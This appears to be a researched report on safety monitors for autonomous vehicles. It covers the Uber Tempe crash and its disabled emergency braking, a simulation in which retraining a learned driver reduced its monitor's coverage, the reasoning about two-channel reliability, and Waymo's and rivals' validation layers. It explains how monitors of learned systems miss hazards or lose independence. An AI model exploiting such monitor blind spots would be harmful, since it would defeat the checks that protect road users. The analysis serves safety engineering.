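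Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. By the formula for a car approaching a wall, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that distance only from 39 mph or less. Under the jerk limit, the brakes also needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. If the car had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have reached Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, the speed would have been about 23 mph. These are rough estimates that ignore delays in the brakes and the slight slowing already under way. Raising the jerk limit without removing the delay would have achieved almost nothing, because only 0.2 seconds remained before impact when the delay ended.

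NASA's taxiing rules use similar delays, and the NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It mainly objects to combining the delay with a rule against braking to soften a crash. A better compromise would have been to alert the operator and brake moderately as soon as the system detected an emergency, then release the brakes if the alarm proved false. The Collins taxiing system uses its SLOW command in much the same way.

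Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo's City Safety system was a system-level monitor with a built-in fallback. It used its own radar and camera to detect people ahead and did not rely on Uber's labels or predicted paths. It warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did not respond.

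Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In the simulation, the factory system detected her on a collision path at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

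The timing is physically plausible. The car was about 26 metres away when the simulated braking began, and it could stop in about 21 metres with the full braking that Tempe police calculated for that road. But Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph. The car had been travelling at 45 mph a few seconds earlier and had only just slowed to about 43 mph for a planned right turn.

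Other tests give a mixed picture:

- Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.
- Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. It avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph.
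- AAA's *Pedestrian Detection Research Fact Sheet* (2019) reports that the pedestrian detection systems it tested were ineffective at night.

City Safety would probably have reduced the impact speed and may well have prevented the crash. The 20 simulated variations were not a random sample of real conditions, so they do not show that it had an 85 per cent chance of preventing the crash.

### Two controllers for one set of brakes

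In the preliminary investigation, quoted by Fortune (2018), Uber said it switched off Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two more specific engineering reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands.

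Uber officials told Streetsblog (2019) that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, and that at the time Uber could not build its software on top of Volvo's braking system. Unlike in a Simplex design, nobody had planned the switch between Uber's software and Volvo's braking, because Volvo had built the monitor to guard a human driver whom Uber then replaced.

By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the priority depends on the circumstances, but the report does not give the rule.

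One simple option is to apply whichever braking command is stronger, but a false alarm from either system would then slow the car, perhaps suddenly. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators do not say how many followed sudden braking. The rule also does not cover cases where one system would brake and the other would steer, as Uber's software planned to do 1.5 seconds before impact.

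Uber could also have kept only Volvo's collision warning. A warning doesn't command the brakes, so it avoids the priority problem, though Uber would still have had to fix the radar interference. In Volvo's simulation, the warning came when the car was about 48 metres away. Stopping from that speed under full braking takes about 22 metres, so the operator would have had a little over a second to react.

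If neither option was ready, Uber could have built equivalent emergency braking into its own software before testing at 45 mph. The NTSB criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities".

### The operator as the last monitor

Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who saw Herzberg as the car left the previous bend would have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking and still stop in time.

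People are poor at watching for rare failures, and research cited in the investigation found that they get worse as failures become rarer. A human monitor can therefore become less reliable as the system improves, even if the person and the instructions stay the same. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber further weakened this layer about five months before the crash by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the operator involved in the crash.

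The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the operator's loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, so it makes little sense to name her as the main cause. She was watching a television show, which was more than a brief lapse and broke Uber's rules. But Green's argument is persuasive as a point about design, because Uber should not have relied on a level of attention that people are known to lack.

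### What one crash can show about monitor placement

The Tempe crash shows that perception can fail for several seconds without any component reporting a fault, and that a measure against false alarms can block a necessary response. It doesn't show how often either happens. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the investigation did not count how often the delay prevented a needless stop or how often an operator took over in time, so no layer's coverage or false-alarm rate can be calculated from this case.

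The crash also leaves open whether Uber should have improved its perception software or added a separate monitor. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Volvo's system would have braked later, 1.4 seconds before impact, but might also have prevented the crash. However, Uber knew about this crash when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle the next unusual case. A monitor with its own sensors might still catch such a case.

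The layers also depended on one another. Uber held back the brakes partly to give the operator time to act, but the software usually worked, which made the operator more likely to stop paying attention. Switching off Volvo's system removed the only automatic layer that did not depend on Uber's perception software.

### Changes after the crash

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on. Uber's own software now braked to soften a crash, kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The NTSB notes that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash. Later driverless cars, including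 Waymo's, also keep a separate check on the main driving software.

The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that the regulators evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and it encouraged other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of these recommendations specifies where a company should put its monitors or requires it to keep a factory braking system on.

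Switching off Volvo's system broke no federal standard, because the US did not require automatic emergency braking in 2018. Regulators have since adopted a rule requiring it, with pedestrian detection, by September 2029. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that in November regulators proposed delaying the deadline until September 2031, saying that the technology had progressed less than expected. One of their aims is to improve how these systems perform in the dark.

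## A simulated car: training the driver makes its safety monitor less effective

After the Tempe crash, Uber improved its driving software and left Volvo's emergency braking on as a separate layer. Developers who retrain a learned driver often do the same, changing the driver many times while the monitor stays as it is. If the monitor's coverage stayed the same too, it would be much cheaper to show that the car is safe, because the crash rate depends on only two numbers:

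crash rate with monitor = crash rate without it × (1 − coverage)

Suppose the target is at most one crash per 100 million km. To show this directly with 95 per cent confidence, the developers must drive the car about 300 million km without a crash. But if they know that the monitor averts 99 per cent of hazards, they only have to show that the driver causes fewer than one hazard per million km, which takes about 3 million km without a hazard. After each retraining, they would repeat only the shorter test.

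Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut "illusory", because a monitor's coverage depends on the driver it monitors. In their simulations, further training made a driver safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe.

### Five drivers and one monitor

The simulated car's driver was an end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. It learned by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Because the network had no separate modules whose outputs the monitor could compare, the monitor could respond only to dangerous driving. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version as a driver.

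The monitor had no learned parts. It compared two successive lidar scans to track objects and estimate the relative speed of anything in front of the car, and it braked if the car came too close to stop in time. The driver used other sensors, so a single sensor fault could not affect both.

Each driver faced 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The normal traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

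The researchers first let each driver run without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor on. If they had started each trip again instead, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard. During the replay, the monitor could therefore brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alarm counted as false, which is a little strict because it includes alarms raised three seconds before a real collision.

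### A safer driver in a less safe car

In normal traffic, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 per km for the first driver to 0.29 for the fifth, though the second driver was safer than the third and fourth. This table compares the two safest drivers, the second and the fifth. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor | Coverage needed to break even |
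|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | 59% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | 60% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | 66% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | 65% |

The fifth driver crashed less often than the second at every traffic level without the monitor, but more often at every level with it. The increase with the monitor on was largest when the number of vehicles was doubled. The second driver's rate was then 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1725 crashes per km, and the fifth driver's was 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.204, or 18 per cent higher.

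The car would have stayed equally safe if the monitor's coverage c had satisfied 0.51 × (1 − c) = 0.1725, which gives c of about 0.66. Because the fifth driver crashed 26 per cent less often, the monitor could have missed 34 per cent of the driver's crashes, instead of 25 per cent, without making the car less safe, but it missed 40 per cent.

The crash rate with the monitor, averaged over the four traffic levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A developer who measured coverage with the second driver and assumed it still held for the fifth would have calculated a rate of 0.107. That estimate is 39 per cent too low, and it would have looked like a large improvement even though the car had become less safe.

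The shortcut would have worked at an earlier stage of training. Coverage hardly changed between the first and second drivers, and the car became safer at every traffic level. The fifth driver was also safer than the first, third and fourth with the monitor on. But a developer could not have known in advance which rounds of training would leave coverage intact.

### Why coverage fell

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the driver learned to handle many of the situations in which it had needed the monitor, so the remaining hazards were more often ones that the monitor handled badly. They don't report which kinds of crash these were. In an invented example, the monitor might avert 90 per cent of crashes into cars ahead but only 10 per cent of crashes with cars coming from the side.

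| Stage | Crashes with cars ahead | Crashes with cars from the side | Coverage | Crashes left with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Training removes 60 crashes with cars ahead | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Training also adds 10 crashes from the side | 20 | 30 | 42% | 29 |

When training removes hazards that the monitor handles well, the monitor's coverage falls, but this alone cannot make the car less safe. The car becomes less safe only if training also adds hazards that the monitor handles badly, as in the last row.

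Something like this probably happened in the simulation. With twice the vehicles, the crashes that the monitor averted fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per km between the second and fifth drivers, while those it missed rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Terrosi and colleagues include newly added hazards in their illustration of how safety can decrease. Another possible cause is that the fifth driver reached difficult places that the second rarely reached, since each run ended at the first crash and the fifth driver got farther along the routes.

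The theory behind the experiment is older and applies to any checker, including monitors around a single component. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that nobody can even define a checker's coverage without specifying what it checks. For each situation x, let θ(x) be the chance that the driver fails and C(x) the chance that the monitor catches the failure. Then

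P(uncaught failure) = P(driver fails) × (1 − average C) − cov(θ, C)

Here C is averaged over all situations, whether or not the driver fails in them. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the monitor tends to do better in situations where the driver does worse.

In the invented example, suppose the car meets the two situations equally often, so the average C is 50 per cent. Multiplying gives an estimate of 50 remaining crashes before training and 25 after all the training, but the true numbers are 26 and 29. Because the estimate after training is too low, a developer cannot even treat it as a safe upper limit.

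According to Popov and Strigini, a change to the driver is guaranteed to make the whole system safer only if it fixes some failures and introduces none. An engineer who corrects one line of code can sometimes show that the change meets this condition. This would be much harder to show for retraining, which can change a network's behaviour in many situations at once.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

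The fall in coverage from 75 to 60 per cent is well supported. Each driver had up to 600 crashes at each traffic level, and with counts anywhere near 600, the fall is too large to be chance.

The rise in the car's crash rate is less certain. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with twice the vehicles, at most about 150 of the second driver's crashes and 240 of the fifth's got past the monitor. With counts that small, an 18 per cent difference in rate could be chance. The rate rose at all four traffic levels, which is more convincing, but the levels share the same routes and the same two networks. All five drivers also came from one training process, so the experiment cannot show how often retraining has this effect.

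*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2021), an earlier presentation of the work, reported a smaller drop in coverage, from 82 per cent for the second driver to 74 per cent for the fifth. Coverage for the first driver was 75 per cent, so it was almost the same at the end of training as at the start. No other group seems to have published a replication.

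The researchers acknowledge that they stopped training early and that even the best driver crashed every two to four kilometres. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles.

The monitor also could not cause a crash, because it could brake only when a collision was already imminent. On a real road, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A driver that learns bold but safe manoeuvres might trigger more unnecessary braking, so improving the driver could make the car less safe in this way too.

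False alarms would have been a serious problem for this monitor. With twice as many vehicles, they rose from 0.4 per cent of time steps for the first driver to 0.8 per cent for the fifth. At ten steps a second, the fifth driver's rate is one false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds on average, though they may come in clusters. A usable version would need a more lenient threshold, which would probably reduce its coverage.

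### When the two probabilities can be multiplied

Engineers have a sound argument for multiplying probabilities in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the station's two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and might be free of design faults.

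Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p(A) be the chance that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p(B) the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, so a failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
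3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The chance of a system failure is therefore at most p(A) × p(B). The assessors must add an allowance for causes that could make both channels fail, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the system should do. In one of the paper's examples, p(A) is 1 in 1,000, p(B) is 1 in 100 and the allowance is 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000.

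This depends on the assumption that B may have no failures at all. It does not work for two channels that are merely reliable, because some situations are hard for both. A failure of A then makes a failure of B more likely, and the covariance comes back. If a monitor has no blind spots, retraining cannot move the driver's errors into one.

The lidar monitor in the simulation certainly had blind spots, so its chance of being imperfect was 1. With twice the vehicles, the upper limit for the fifth driver is 0.51 × 1 = 0.51 crashes per km, the same as without a monitor. That limit is correct but useless, because the monitor actually reduced the rate to 0.204. Even a single miss in final testing has the same effect on the limit, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel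 in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, but a monitor that misses a quarter or more of all crashes is far from quasi-perfect too.

The same distinction limits Hobbs and colleagues' claim that, with run-time assurance, engineers need not recheck the safety mechanism whenever the main controller changes. This holds when engineers have proved the monitor and fallback safe for any command the controller might give. If the case for the monitor rests on coverage measured in tests, engineers need to measure that coverage again after each change.

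### Perfect software, imperfect rule

A monitor can also correctly apply a rule that is wrong for the situation. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

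A rule matches the hazard better in some situations than in others, so Littlewood and Rushby treat this match as a matter of reliability, to which the idea of perfection doesn't apply. This makes their result hard to use for cars. Engineers might prove that a monitor always brakes when an object ahead is within stopping distance, but braking may not prevent a collision with a car coming from the side. The share of crashes the monitor prevents would still depend on how the driver tends to fail.

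Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the monitor's rules from the safety case for the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computers had calculated the right pump commands, but a fault kept the commands from reaching the pumps. The aircraft's warning computer ignored a separate low-fuel warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

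They see little benefit in checking whether individual components meet their requirements, because critical aviation software nearly always does. That reasoning does not apply to learned components, which often make mistakes and have no complete specification. Their argument supports adding a system-level monitor to a learned driver, but it gives no reason to avoid monitoring the network as well.

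A claim that a learned monitor is perfect would be hard to support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that the classical approach requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for machine learning. Retraining the driver can therefore change a learned monitor's coverage too.

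### Measuring again after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the driver and the monitor together after every change to the driver. A direct way to do this in simulation is to replay the new driver's crashes with the monitor on, as they did.

Measuring the monitor's coverage gets harder as the driver improves. To measure a coverage of about 60 per cent to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 370 crashes. The fifth driver would produce that many in about 720 km with twice the vehicles. A driver that causes one hazard per million km would need 370 million km, which is more than the distance required by the direct test that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

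Developers can produce more failures artificially, for example by adding faults to the software, but this can change the mix of failures that the monitor faces. Popov and Strigini accept the method for some hardware faults, because exposing a computer to stronger radiation of the kind it will meet in use makes faults more frequent but should leave their mix much the same. They see no such reason to trust artificial software faults, which may not resemble real ones. The same doubt applies to a simulator that concentrates on dangerous scenes, unless the developers know how often each scene occurs on the road and how the new driver behaves in it.

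A new version of a car may not have to build its safety record from nothing. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines when the old version's record can count towards the new one, since repeating substantial road tests for every version seems too expensive. Its strongest result requires the assessor to be confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident of this, a long enough failure-free record for the old version supports 95 per cent confidence that the new version meets its target, before the new version has driven at all.

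Adding an independent monitor to an existing car can satisfy this condition, as long as the monitor cannot cause crashes itself. But the simulation shows that developers who retrain the driver under an existing monitor cannot assume that the car has improved, even if they are sure that the driver has.

The choice of training data may also affect coverage. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) repairs a learned controller with extra training data from a monitor's warnings. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the loss of coverage worse, but leave the question open. That seems likely, because the alarms come from hazards that the monitor already detects. Crashes that the monitor missed would be more useful as training data. If the driver learned to avoid those without making new mistakes, both coverage and safety would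 improve.

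## Waymo's robotaxis: a separate check on the plans of large driving models

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities, and by August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. A few large learned models interpret the sensor data and plan the car's path, and a separate validation layer checks each plan. Waymo has published an outline of this architecture, but very little about how well the validation layer works.

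### A few large models in place of many small ones

Early self-driving software had a separate module for each task, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars or recognising a green light. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues that nobody can maintain such a collection at scale, and that fewer, larger models make better use of data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three main parts:

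- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the model has learned in training.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, for example, it can prompt the car to turn around.
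- The world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

Waymo trains these parts together, so an error in the final trajectory can lead to corrections in all of them. The embeddings let the parts share details that engineers didn't specify in advance. Waymo also keeps the explicit outputs (objects, their attributes and road elements such as lanes), partly so that the car can check its driving in real time.

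### Which checks survive when modules merge

The end-to-end driver in the CARLA simulation gave its monitor no intermediate results to compare. Waymo's design falls between that driver and a system like Apollo.

| Check | Many separate modules | Waymo's published design | One network that outputs only commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare camera, lidar and radar detections | Yes | No, unless separate detectors remain | No |
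| Trace a fault to one task | Yes | Partly | No |
| Look for objects that move impossibly fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare detected lanes with a map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check the plan against detected obstacles | Yes | Yes | Only with a separate detector |
| Check commands against the car's physical limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest loss in Waymo's design is the comparison between sensors. In the Apollo experiment, the radar detected a deer that the camera network had missed, and the mismatch raised an alarm. Waymo's encoder combines the sensor data inside one network. This should help it miss fewer objects, but when it does miss one, there are no separate lists of detections to compare. Waymo could keep a simple detector for each sensor to make this comparison, though neither post mentions one.

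Merging modules also changes how designers can monitor them. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Their example of a typical self-driving car has eight vision components, so it would need eight detectors. A merged encoder might need only one, but its alarm wouldn't show whether the problem affects traffic lights or pedestrians, which makes it harder to choose a mild response. One detector would probably raise fewer false alarms than eight, though.

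The explicit outputs still allow several checks. If a parked van appears to jump five metres in a tenth of a second, the object list is wrong. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that engineers can also test the encoder separately before release by checking whether it finds every object known to be in a scene.

But the world decoder also uses the embeddings, so the object list doesn't record everything that influenced a trajectory. If the encoder lists a pedestrian and the decoder plans a path through her anyway, checking the path against the list would still catch the error. But if the encoder misses her, a validation layer that relies on the same list will approve the path.

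### How independent is the validation layer?

At least some of the information for checking a plan seems to come from the model that made it, although Waymo calls the layer "independent". According to the December post, the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the trajectories themselves. Waymo has not said whether the layer also detects obstacles itself, for example from raw lidar data as Perception Simplex does.

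As an invented example, suppose the planner proposes 100 dangerous trajectories. In 60 cases, the encoder listed every object and the planner chose badly. In the other 40, the encoder missed an object. A layer that relies on the encoder's list and catches 95 per cent of the bad choices has a coverage of 57 per cent. Catching all of them would raise coverage only to 60 per cent. Keeping the original layer and adding a separate obstacle detector that finds 90 per cent of the missed objects would raise it to 93 per cent.

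Volvo's braking system in the Tempe crash had this kind of independence, since it used its own radar and camera.

### A learned monitor for a learned planner

In August 2026, Waymo described the layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This design departs from the Simplex premise that the monitor is much simpler than the component it guards.

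Calculating the physical limits doesn't require machine learning. A car going round a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If the tyres can provide 6 metres per second squared, the car's maximum speed on a bend with a radius of 25 metres is about 12 metres per second. Engineers could verify a program that does this calculation.

Traffic laws are harder to check. A program can compare the car's speed with a limit stored in a map, but the car may also have to judge whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross, or obey a police officer who waves it through a red light. Strict rules can also reject good driving. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, shows a car moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle when the road ahead is clear. A monitor that enforced a simple ban on entering that lane would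 raise a false alarm. So Waymo has a good reason to use learning for at least part of the check.

The layer's guarantees depend on how it combines its learned and conventional checks, which Waymo has not explained. If a trajectory has to pass both, an error in the learned check can cause a needless rejection, but it can't let through a trajectory that breaks a physical limit. Whatever engineers have proved about the physical check still holds. If the learned check can overrule the others, their guarantees depend on the learned model being right. Waymo's phrase "hard backstop" suggests that a trajectory must pass both, at least for physical limits.

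A learned monitor might still be easier to get right than a learned planner, because judging a plan is often easier than making one. In Sha's sorting example, the program that checks the order of the list doesn't need to be able to sort. The advantage is smaller in driving, because the layer can't judge whether a trajectory risks a collision without predicting what other road users will do, and that prediction is a large part of what makes planning hard.

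Coverage can fall as the driver improves, so Waymo also has to measure the layer's coverage again whenever it retrains its models, which it does continually. It has strong tools for this, including a realistic simulator and an AI "Critic" that searches driving records for mistakes. The Critic works on recordings, so it is not a runtime monitor. Thirumalai writes that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned to recognise some hazard, the planner may make a mistake that neither the Critic nor the simulator reveals. Waymo also hasn't published whether the validation layer comes from the same model.

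### Checking operating conditions with imperfect sensing

Even the calculation for the bend depends on conditions the car has to detect. On a wet road, the tyres might provide only 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, which lowers the limit from about 12 to 8.7 metres per second. If the car wrongly classifies the road as dry, a correctly programmed check will still approve 10 metres per second, and the car may slide.

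A learned detector of rain or fog also makes errors. The National Academies explain that developers have to collect examples of all the ways the car could leave its permitted conditions to train one. The developers then have to choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms.

That is difficult when departures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 trips are foggy, and a detector detects fog on 98 per cent of those trips but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear ones. It will catch 49 foggy trips and raise about 100 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

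Novelty detectors can miss unusual objects because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not capture what is unusual about a new object. If every lorry in the training data was upright, the network may never have learned a feature for orientation, and a detector that reads the network's internal values could miss an overturned lorry. The National Academies conclude that developers can't check before deployment whether the training data covered all the variation that matters. This limit applies to a learned validation layer as much as to the planner it checks.

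According to Waymo, radar can detect objects through rain, fog and dust that obscure the cameras. A monitor could therefore detect fog without a fog detector, by looking for objects that the radar detects and the cameras don't. This is another reason to keep some detections separate even when the main model no longer needs them.

### The case for a single network

Tesla and the British company Wayve favour a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions. Tesla's Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning loses critical information, including how uncertain the perception is. In one of his examples, the car recognised that a group of geese on the road weren't crossing, backed up and drove around them. A conventional planner that received only the label "bird" and a position could not have judged that the geese weren't crossing. He also argues that a single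 network responds in a predictable time, which is valuable in a car.

Tesla can still examine what the network has learned by prompting it to output objects, traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in plain language. In a February talk, Elluswamy (2026) explains that developers can detach these outputs when the car is driving and use them only for debugging. Tesla evaluates the driving network with a second network, which generates realistic video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Engineers use it to replay old failures with the latest software and to create new hazards, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's path. Elluswamy says Tesla can verify each network independently because it trains them differently.

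These are good ways to find mistakes before release, but they can't stop a mistake on the road. Elluswamy describes no separate runtime check on the network's commands in either talk, though Tesla may have one. The explicit outputs have the same limitation as Waymo's object list, because they come from the network being checked, which could describe a scene correctly and still steer badly.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, objects more directly to adding conventional safeguards. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that combining a rule-based system with a learned one can produce "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. The puddle example shows why he may be right about some hybrids. If the learned planner handles unusual situations better than the rules do, the rules will tend to interfere in those situations.

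His objection is weaker against a check that intervenes only when a collision is imminent, because it doesn't have to judge how the car should handle puddles. Kendall also says that developers can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that Wayve needs an architecture that is "functionally safe". A diagram of Wayve's system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

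Waymo responds that it tried pure end-to-end systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai says that these systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has not published the results behind this statement, and Axios notes that stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Tesla and Wayve haven't published a comparison that would settle the question either.

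NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which the company presented in January 2026, runs an end-to-end learned driving stack alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". This design is closer to Simplex than Waymo's layer is. A conventional planner still needs the positions of obstacles, so the safety stack's independence depends on where it gets that information.

| Company | What plans the driving | Runtime check described publicly | Human supervision |
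|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A few large models | Separate AI-based layer checks each trajectory | No driver in the car |
| Tesla | One network | None in Elluswamy's two talks | Driver in customers' cars, none in some Austin robotaxis |
| Wayve | One network | "Safety expert sub-system", without details | Licensed driver in its London service |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end stack | Parallel classical stack | Driver in the car |

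The London service therefore has a person as a runtime monitor, with the weaknesses that the Tempe crash exposed. IoT Insider reports that Wayve launched the service with Uber in September 2026.

The companies' architectures are more similar than one would expect from their arguments. Waymo also trains its models end to end, and its researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that there is "no consensus yet" on whether a system should have one component or a few. For monitoring, the number of components matters less than whether a separate check runs while the car is driving. A developer could add such a check to a single network too, provided the check had its own way of detecting obstacles.

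The form of the network's output also affects how early such a check can react. Tesla's network issues a steering and acceleration command 36 times a second. At 15 metres per second, the car moves only about 40 centimetres between commands, so a monitor can't tell much from a single command about where the car will be in three seconds. It can still test whether the car could brake safely after carrying out the command, as Simplex does. But it can't reject a plan to run a red light until the car is almost too close to stop. A monitor that receives a whole trajectory can reject the plan earlier.

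### Why the fleet's safety record can't isolate the layer

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is important evidence about the whole system but very weak evidence about the validation layer, because a good planner with a weak layer can have the same crash rate as a poor planner with a strong one.

Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 50 million miles, and the layer never causes one. That record could come from an excellent planner with the same crash rate on its own and a layer that contributes nothing. It could also come from a planner a hundred times worse, with one serious crash per 500,000 miles, and a layer that averts 99 per cent of them.

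Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers doesn't separate these possibilities, since the cars also have different sensors, detailed maps and a planner that isn't affected by fatigue. Comparing the record over time doesn't separate them either, because Waymo changes the models as the miles accumulate. Waymo (2026) also uses a reference model of a careful, competent human driver to assess how well its cars avoid collisions. This is a better benchmark than an average driver, but Waymo is still assessing the complete system.

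Tesla's data has a similar problem. Elluswamy reports that Tesla customers' cars travel at least twice as far between collisions when the self-driving software is on as when people drive manually. The person supervising the software can also prevent crashes, so the figure reflects both the network's performance and the human monitor's.

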